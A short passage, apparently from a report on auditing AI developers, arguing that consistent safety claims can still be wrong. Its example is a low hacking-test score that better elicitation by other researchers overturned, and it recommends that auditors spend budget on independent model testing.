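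A developer's statements can also be consistent but wrong. If Meta had copied its 5% score on hacking tests into every document it published, a consistency audit would have found nothing wrong, even though other researchers scored 100% with the same model. Only a new test with better elicitation could have revealed the error, so auditors should spend part of their budget testing models, and first check the estimates that the most important safeguards depend on.
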